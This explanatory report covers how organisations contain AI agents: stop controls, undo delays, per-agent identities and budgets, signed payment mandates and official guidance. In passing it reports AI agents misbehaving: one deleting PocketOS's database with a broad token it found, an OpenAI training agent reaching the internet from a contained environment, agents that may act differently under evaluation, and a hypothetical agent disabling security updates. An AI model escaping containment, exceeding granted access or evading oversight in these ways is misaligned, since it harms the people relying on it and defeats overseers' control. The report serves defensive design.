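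The rule requires controls designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also stop orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. The rule covers orders sent over a short period as well as single orders, so splitting a large mistake into small pieces should not hide it.

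Knight had assessed its controls before the rule came into force and concluded that it complied. Its compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen couldn't block anything. Auditors can make the same mistake with an AI agent if they check only that each control does what its manual describes.

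The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it used leftover test data for real trading. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The company also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, whether its capital limits could stop orders automatically.

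An undo period would have worked less well for Knight than for PocketOS. Restoring PocketOS's database harmed nobody, but cancelling a trade takes something away from the other party. Knight's orders had also moved prices, by more than 10% in 37 stocks, so other people had already traded at the wrong prices. A limit that blocks orders before they trade avoids the question of whose trades to cancel. However, it will sometimes block a large order that a customer wants, and somebody then has to be available to raise the limit.

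Knight's monitoring screen was not an adequate way to contain such a fault by the audit's standard. A faster or clearer screen would have helped the staff, but a program can exceed a limit long before anyone reads the screen.

### The pace of attacks in late 2026

Programs at PocketOS and Knight caused damage by mistake, but an attacker can also use an agent to cause damage deliberately before anyone responds. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, dealt with software that uses AI agents to carry out attacks. Many of these tools began as ways for organisations to test their own defences.

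Martin reports that the agency found these tools faster and more persistent, and that they also searched exhaustively and learned quickly from failed attempts. A forgotten key or unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes. Even so, the agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The response-time condition helps explain that judgment, because it applies only once an attack has begun. An organisation that has already cancelled an old key doesn't have to notice anyone trying to use it. Suppose it looks for forgotten keys every 90 days (an invented interval). A key left exposed at a random time then stays exposed for 45 days on average. That interval may have been tolerable when attackers took months to find an exposed key, but it gives almost no protection when they need minutes. Keys that expire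 automatically after a day would help much more than an analyst who reads alerts faster.

The agency describes the current tools as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. Any quiet attacks already taking place would be less likely to appear in its evidence. Noise shortens the time defenders take to notice an attack, but someone still has to decide how to respond, even when the alert comes at three in the morning.

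Defenders can't simply use agents to match attackers' speed. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, and David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payroll system causes an outage.

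NCSC returned to the subject in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in the most advanced AI models changes the risk for every organisation. The November finding that the weaknesses were familiar applied to the attacks seen up to then, so it may not hold for attackers who get stronger models.

Organisations don't have a reliable figure for how quickly they must respond to an attack. Security companies publish average attack times from the cases they handle, but their clients may not be typical, and even an accurate average can mislead. Suppose half of all attackers take 20 minutes to reach the data they want and half take 100 (invented figures). The average is an hour, so a team that can respond in 45 minutes may think it is fast enough, but it would be too late to stop half of them. The team should plan for the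 20-minute attackers and rely on a 45-minute response only for damage it can undo.

### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

A stop control halts an agent that is already running. One failed at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet from an environment that was supposed to contain it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

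The episode lasted about 162 minutes, and a person noticed the problem after 12 to 15 minutes. A better alarm would have made little difference, because almost all the delay came between then and the end of the run, as it had at Knight.

OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that stops research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company included the 35-second stop in the wider safeguards it set out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reported. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

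*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the stop works. Monitoring software sends the system the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse if it doesn't. Those computers keep a temporary copy of recent permissions, so the refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. OpenAI is trying to make the refusal immediate.

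The system also refuses all requests if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. This is safer, because an agent or an intruder gains nothing by disabling the control. But a fault in this one central system can halt every job it covers. It covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for the models it offers to the public.

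The 35 seconds are measured from the decision to stop, so they correspond only to *act* in the response-time condition. By Crane's account, the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Even if somebody had decided to stop the agent as soon as the deletion began, a stop that took the full 35 seconds would have come 26 seconds too late.

Stopping the agent can greatly reduce longer-lasting harm. The table below assumes that a person or program takes one minute to notice and decide, so the agent stops after 95 seconds.

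| Harm | Time to completion | What a stop after 95 seconds would save |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | 9 seconds, by the founder's account | Nothing |
| Knight's mistaken trades | 45 minutes | About $444 million of the $460 million loss, if it had grown evenly |
| Copying a million records at 50 a second (invented) | Under 6 hours | 995,250 records |

Stopping a model's output doesn't recall instructions that the agent has already sent. If the agent has started a separate program to copy files, that program may keep running after the agent stops. An abrupt stop can also cause damage, for example by leaving a database half moved between servers. A stop control should therefore cancel the agent's access tokens and end any programs the agent started, and the operator should know how to recover a task that stopped midway.

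Some US politicians want to make stop controls compulsory. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Stan reports doubts that a single switch would work, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. California's governor has told state officials to advance such a switch and to check regularly that it works. These checks may be the most useful part, because OpenAI didn't find out that its automatic stop didn't work until it needed it.

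A stop control works against harm that builds up for longer than the response takes, but not against a single irreversible action that finishes sooner. To protect against such an action, the system would have to prevent it beforehand or keep a way to undo it.

### When a delay works

A delay gives people time to respond, but they may not be able to use it. The delay has to cover every route to the action, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. An auditor should also look for ways to end the delay early. If the account that deletes the data can also empty the recycle bin, an agent that finds the disk full may do both.

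Somebody also has to learn of the deletion before the undo period ends. When a live database disappears, customers complain within minutes, so 48 hours is probably enough. If an agent deletes an archive that people open twice a year, nobody will notice within two days, so the system has to send a notice. It should go to a person who didn't request the deletion, through a channel the agent doesn't manage. An agent that sorts its owner's email could file the warning where the owner won't see it.

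The delay also has to outlast the longest period when nobody is checking the system. Suppose an agent deletes the archive at six on a Friday evening and the staff return 63 hours later, at nine on Monday morning. A 48-hour undo period would have ended on Sunday evening. A 72-hour period would leave them nine hours to respond, but it would also end before they returned if Monday were a public holiday.

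People stop reading notices when they get too many, just as reviewers stop reading permission prompts. An agent may delete thousands of temporary files in an ordinary day. The undo period can cover all of them, but the system should notify someone only about deletions that could cause serious harm if missed.

An undo period helps only if people can actually reverse the action, and do so quickly enough. PocketOS's data survived, but the company was offline for about 30 hours, partly because the backups appeared to be gone. An organisation can measure its recovery time by deleting a test database and having an employee restore it. If restoring takes eight hours, the business will be without its data for at least that long, however long the undo period is.

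Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential report, and a company may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Any delay therefore has to come before the action takes effect. Some email services hold a message for a few seconds after the sender presses the button, which helps a sender who is still looking at the screen and notices a wrong address. But an agent that sends the same message may have moved on to its next task, and its owner may not look until the evening. The hold would have to last hours for the owner to catch a mistake, or somebody would need to approve the message first.

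### The cost for urgent work

Delays can do harm when the work is urgent. If a company accidentally publishes customers' addresses, a 48-hour wait before the page disappears would make the leak worse. A soft delete helps here because it hides the data immediately and delays only the permanent erasure. But if the data is dangerous to keep, such as a file of stolen passwords, even a hidden copy is a risk.

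Actions that protect the system should have no delay. An employee who cancels a stolen token, pauses a payment or disconnects a faulty trading program is trying to respond in time, and a mandatory wait would help the attacker or prolong the fault. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". That is a good rule for most systems, but cancelling the wrong token can bring a service down, so the service's owner needs a quick way to issue another.

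Delaying deletion also takes up storage. Suppose automated tests create and delete 100 temporary databases of 50 gigabytes each every day (invented figures). Keeping each one for 48 hours means storing about 10 terabytes of unwanted data. The company could exempt databases that it marks as temporary when it creates them. It should not let an agent add that mark later, because the agent could then use it to skip the delay.

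A rough calculation can show whether a delay is worth its cost. If a share *p* of actions are mistakes, each mistake would cost *L*, and a delay would let people reverse nearly all of them, the delay saves about *p* × *L* per action. Suppose one deletion in 2,000 is a mistake that would cost €50,000. The delay then saves an average of €25 per deletion. That justifies spending a euro on storage for each deletion, but not losing €500 of work each time an engineer has to wait. An agent may make mistakes more or less often than the staff it replaces, so the organisation should estimate *p* again once agents do the work.

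For the few urgent cases, an organisation can provide an emergency bypass that lets an action take effect immediately if a second person agrees. The agent should not be able to use the bypass alone, and the log should record who used it and why. If staff need the bypass every day, the delay is too long or covers actions that don't need a delay.

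## Giving agents their own identities and limits

A delay gives people time to undo what an agent did, but they also need to know that an agent did it. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log normally lists the actions of both under the employee's name. The agent also gets all the employee's permissions, including some that the employer could grant generously only because a person would use them slowly.

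NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, reports that people now commonly give agents their own passwords and other credentials. Running an agent on a laptop under the owner's account has much the same effect. Sometimes an agent can be recognized by its speed, for example when it opens 4,000 invoices in ten minutes. But if it sends one email mid-afternoon, it leaves the same trace as its owner would. An employee may therefore be blamed for a folder the agent deleted, or may delete one on purpose and blame the agent.

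The tools that connect agents to other services often encourage this. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link agents to tools and data. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the main standard for giving a program limited access to an account. Many of these connectors may have few users, so the figures are a better guide to what developers have published than to what companies run.

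### The repair, in order

Fixing these controls starts with giving each agent its own identity, because the other limits are applied to that identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys. A register lists the agents and their roles, and systems refuse any agent that isn't on it. Somebody also has to compare the register with the agents that are running, or an agent left over from a trial may keep its access for years.

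Next comes a record of who delegated what to the agent. Without one, a person can get an agent to do something that they may not do themselves, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. In the agencies' example, an employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent may delete files, so it deletes the logs. A system that knows who asked can apply a stricter rule:

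permitted = (agent's permissions) ∩ (requester's permissions) ∩ (the task's scope)

Here ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets. The employee had no right to delete firewall logs, so the agent couldn't do it for them either. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the same rule applies, so permissions can't grow along the chain.

The agent then needs short-lived tokens that each work for one service and a few kinds of action. NIST also recommends tying tokens to a key that the agent holds, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The service should check permissions at every call. The agencies warn that a system which checks them only when the agent starts may let the agent keep using a permission that no longer applies.

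A short lifetime limits time, so it protects less when the holder is fast. In 15 minutes, the clerk in the million-records example could open 45 records, while a program reading 50 a second could open 45,000. That is why the agent also needs a total budget. If an agent performs *v* actions a second, its token lasts *L* seconds and its remaining budget is *B*, the most it can do with that token is

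exposure = the smaller of *v* × *L* and *B*

An agent limited to 2,000 records can open no more than that, however fast it runs. The limit has to apply to the whole task, since an agent that gets a fresh allowance with each new token has no real limit. Helper agents should draw on the same total for the same reason.

Agents need separate limits on money, data and deletions, and the choice of unit matters as much as it does for a rate limit. PocketOS's agent found a token with overly broad permissions and did its damage with a single deletion, so a cap on the number of deletions would not have helped the company as a cap on the amount of data deleted would have.

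Finally, a person should confirm actions that the organisation has named in advance, such as paying a new supplier. The agencies recommend that the system's designers or operators choose these actions. An agent that made the choice itself might classify an action that needs confirmation as routine.

### One delegation from grant to expiry

In this invented example, Marta Ruiz works in accounts at a furniture importer. She asks an agent to check November's invoices against deliveries and pay the invoices that match.

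| Time | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ruiz signs the grant | Agent "invoices-07" may read November's invoices and delivery notes and pay suppliers until 17:00. Budget: 2,000 documents, €5,000, no deletions. New suppliers need her confirmation |
| 09:01 | The agent gets its first token | Valid for 15 minutes, for the accounts system only |
| 10:40 | The agent starts a helper to read scanned delivery notes | The helper may read 300 documents, which count towards the 2,000, and may not pay anyone |
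| 11:15 | The agent tries to pay €640 to a new supplier | The system holds the payment |
| 11:31 | Ruiz confirms the payment on her phone | The supplier, account number and amount that she saw |
| 13:05 | The agent tries to delete 12 duplicate invoices | Refused, because the grant allows no deletions |
| 14:20 | The agent has spent €4,880 and tries to pay another €300 | Refused, because the total would reach €5,180 |
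| 16:50 | The agent renews its token | Valid for 10 minutes, because the grant ends at 17:00 |
| 17:00 | The grant expires | 1,460 documents read, €4,880 paid, one confirmation, two refusals |

An investigator could later see that Ruiz approved one payment individually, approved the others only through a general rule, and never authorised a deletion. If she wants the last €300 paid, she has to sign a new grant, and the increase appears under her name. The agent must not be able to edit these records, so the agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs.

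### A hardware-held key for the agent

Passkeys protect people well against stolen credentials, but they normally require a gesture from the user each time, so an agent can't use one to work through a long task. Ganesan's November 2026 proposal, the Agent Authenticator, adapts passkeys for agents. A separate program keeps the agent's private keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The agent can request signatures from this program but never has access to the keys.

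The software that runs the agent, rather than the language model, identifies the service from the live network connection. If a planted link leads the agent to a lookalike site, the authenticator has no key for that site. The authenticator's signature covers the service's new challenge, the requested action and a counter that increases with each signature, so an attacker cannot reuse an old one.

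A valid signature proves that a particular piece of hardware signed this request for this service under a grant still in force. It also includes a rating, from 0 to 3, of how well the hardware protects the key. A laptop would typically reach level 2. Level 3 requires a cloud environment that isolates the agent's code as well.

On a laptop, the signature doesn't prove which program requested it. The authenticator refuses requests from programs it didn't launch, but Ganesan acknowledges that this is a software check, which an intruder with administrator rights can defeat.

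A human approver is involved at two points. Before the agent can use a key, the approver reads a plain-language description of what the agent may do and signs this "mandate" with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry time and the actions that need fresh approval. When the agent attempts an action that needs fresh approval, the approver's phone shows a summary of it, and the approval covers only that action. Routine actions need no approval beyond the mandate.

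Ganesan excludes four threats from the analysis:

- an attacker with administrator control of the developer's machine
- physical attacks on the secure hardware
- a compromised identity provider, the system that vouches for a company's users
- an approver who knowingly approves harm

Excluding the dishonest approver is reasonable, since a signature only shows that an authorised person agreed, and an organisation worried about bribed insiders can require two approvers. Careless approval is a bigger problem for the design, and Ganesan leaves it to future user studies. It also weakens Ganesan's claim that the design would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole developers' tokens and published copies of itself in their software packages. That claim rests partly on each publication needing approval, and a developer who approves several releases a day might well have approved one more.

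The proposed mandate also doesn't cap an agent's total activity. The counter detects copied keys but doesn't limit how often the agent acts, so an agent allowed to read customer records could read all of them at full speed. The authenticator would be a convenient place to keep a running total, because every action that needs a credential passes through it.

Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, so nobody has measured how fast it is or how people use it. The judgments about past attacks come from comparing the design with reports of those attacks.

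### Delegation through OAuth and signed web agents

OAuth already provides much of what is needed to give agents their own identities and limits. A user can authorise a program to act on an account without giving it the password. An extension called token exchange allows the access token to name both the person and the program acting for them, so a log can record "Ruiz's agent" instead of "Ruiz". A newer draft extension lets a company use its identity provider to control which applications an agent may reach.

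Ganesan criticizes OAuth because its tokens usually work for anyone who holds them and because it doesn't specify where the program must keep its keys. The Agent Authenticator would add evidence about the key and the machine to an OAuth exchange, so the two designs can work together. A company can start using OAuth now and tie its tokens to keys, even if nobody ever builds the authenticator.

Both approaches assume that the service has already registered the agent or trusts a provider that has, which is often not true of a public website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that automated programs sign their web requests. The site looks up the matching public key in a directory at a standard address and checks the signature.

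Giving agents their own identities would help sites that want to admit some of them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition told NIST that existing bot detection mainly blocks automation and doesn't check whether a person has authorised an agent. A signature on a web request identifies the agent but doesn't show who sent the agent or what that person allowed.

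IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related draft, would let agents publish a "card" stating their purpose and expected request rate. A site could use the card to set a rate limit but would still have to enforce the limit itself.

| | What a valid credential shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth with token exchange | Which program is acting, for whom and with what permissions | Whether a thief holds the token, unless it is tied to a key |
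| Signed web requests | Which automated program sent the request | Who authorised it, and for what |
| Agent Authenticator | Which hardware-held key signed, under whose mandate, and whether a person approved this action | Whether the approver paid attention, and how much the agent may do in total |

### Purchases with and without the buyer

An online shop normally assumes that the buyer has seen the total before paying. AP2, an agent payment protocol that began at Google, makes that assumption explicit in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* by defining two modes, "Human Present" and "Human Not Present".

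When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs its exact contents and price. The buyer then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model. After proving who they are, for example with a fingerprint, the buyer approves two signed statements. One authorises the purchase and goes to the merchant, and the other authorises the payment and goes to the company that supplies the payment credential. Both contain a cryptographic summary of the merchant's basket, so the agent can't swap the goods afterwards.

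A buyer who will be absent approves only a set of conditions beforehand, again on the trusted surface. Suppose a buyer wants running shoes in size 42 for at most €120 by Friday. They sign those conditions and leave. The agent later finds a pair for €110 and signs the final purchase with its own key. The buyer's signed conditions name that key, so another agent can't use them. The merchant checks the basket against the conditions, and the credential supplier checks the payment. The specification recommends that the conditions expire as soon as the task allows.

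A purchase can also switch modes. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant or credential supplier can report that a condition is unresolved, and the buyer then has to approve the final basket. In a dispute, the signed statements show whether the buyer agreed to the specific shoes or only to a rule that they met.

An auditor should check whose key signed for the buyer. AP2 lets a "trusted agent provider" sign with its own key instead of the buyer's. The merchant then has only the provider's word that the buyer approved anything, which is much weaker evidence that the buyer was present than a signature from the buyer's own device.

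The specification forbids the agent to reuse the conditions for another purchase unless the first was rejected. But it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the credential supplier should enforce the rule too. Otherwise an agent could buy ten pairs at €110, each within the €120 limit.

The rules may still change. AP2's project page says that standardisation will continue in working groups at FIDO, the industry alliance behind passkeys.

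### What official guidance says

None of the current guidance on agent identity is binding, including the general advice published by the six agencies. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which is stricter than most companies will like.

NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for a demonstration project, published for comment. One of its questions is how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The project would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help a public website much at first. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for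 Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by one of the draft's authors. NIST plans to publish a practical guide eventually, but its project page still invites comments.

OWASP, a community project on software security, publishes a voluntary list of the ten main risks for agents. The list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes the abuse of identities and privileges. The identity vendor Descope quotes its advice to "issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task", which is close to what NIST and the agencies recommend.

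OAuth's token exchange has been a published standard since 2020, and the method for tying tokens to keys has been one since 2023. Meunier and Major's proposal is still a working draft, which expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed. Even a published standard binds only those who adopt it or commit to it by contract, and the same is true of every "MUST" in AP2.

The main disagreement is over how often a person should approve an agent's actions. The agencies want a person to approve any action beforehand if it has a high impact or is hard to reverse. For moderate risks they suggest approval by several agents, though agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals more broadly to keep a person reviewing, approving and monitoring what their agents do.

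NIST's blog post warns that relying too heavily on human approval causes "consent fatigue", and that people who click "allow" by reflex no longer provide real accountability. One possible remedy it mentions is approving a "flight plan" for a whole task. OWASP recommends human approval when an agent's goal changes, but also lists the risk that an agent's confident explanations will mislead people into approving harmful actions.

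Anthropic's study of permission prompts supports NIST's warning for routine steps. An organisation can follow both NIST and the agencies by keeping its list of named actions short and counting each person's daily approvals.

### Checking the repair on one's own systems

An organisation should test its new limits before relying on them. It should first agree in writing which systems and accounts the test covers, and who can stop it. It is safest to test on a copy of the system with invented records, because the test will delete data if a limit on deletion doesn't work.

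The testers then replay a week of the agents' ordinary work under the new limits. Suppose the agents attempt 4,000 legitimate actions and the controls refuse 60 of them, a false-block rate of 1.5% (invented figures). If an employee needs four minutes to sort out each refusal, they take four hours a week in total. The testers should record which rule caused each one. If 50 of the 60 involve one folder that somebody forgot to include, adding that folder is much safer than loosening every rule.

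Next, the testers check each limit through every route, including the screen, the API, the command line, export tools and helper agents. A request just inside the limit should succeed, and one just outside it should fail. If a limit is shared across routes, they should test the routes in combination. For example, if the limit is 2,000 documents, an agent that reads 1,200 through the API should get only 800 more through the export tool. The testers should also try an expired token, and withdraw a permission mid-task to see whether the next call fails.

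A few tests per route are enough for a limit that only counts. A classifier needs many more, because it can give the right answer several times and then miss. If it stops all *n* dangerous test actions, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a miss, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, and those tests don't measure how well the classifier stops dangers unlike the ones tested.

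The organisation should repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or the surrounding product changes. A new model may try routes that the old one never used, and an update can open a new route to protected data, as the fault in Microsoft's Copilot did. Old results are useful for comparison, because a limit that blocked 60 actions last time and none this time may have stopped working.

The agencies warn that agents may behave differently when somebody is evaluating them. Testers should therefore compare their results with logs from ordinary use.

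### Cost, lock-in and mistaken purposes

Software can easily issue thousands of tokens a day, but people have to decide what each agent needs. If a company has 200 agents and somebody spends half an hour a quarter reviewing each one's permissions, the reviews take 100 hours a quarter (these figures are also invented). Staff in a hurry will be tempted to give an agent their own password instead. NIST's post recognises this problem for consumers and argues that the secure way of using an agent also has to be the easy one.

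Separate identities can also make an organisation dependent on its suppliers. If one vendor runs the register, issues the tokens and stores the delegation records, switching to another may mean rebuilding all three. Open standards make switching easier but don't remove the dependence. Ganesan notes that the Agent Authenticator would ultimately rely on hardware and cloud companies to vouch for their own devices. Signed web requests carry a similar risk. If large sites admit only agents from well-known companies, they could turn away a volunteer's agent even though its signature is valid.

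A harder problem is that an agent can use a valid credential for a mistaken purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent whose job is to maximize a system's uptime, and which turns off security updates because they require restarts. The agent has its own identity and may have permission to change those settings, so it would pass every identity check.

Ruiz's agent could likewise have matched the wrong invoices and paid €4,880 to real suppliers who had delivered nothing that month. The delegation record would show who authorised the payments, and the budget would keep the loss below €5,000. Somebody would still have to compare the payments with the deliveries to discover the mistake.
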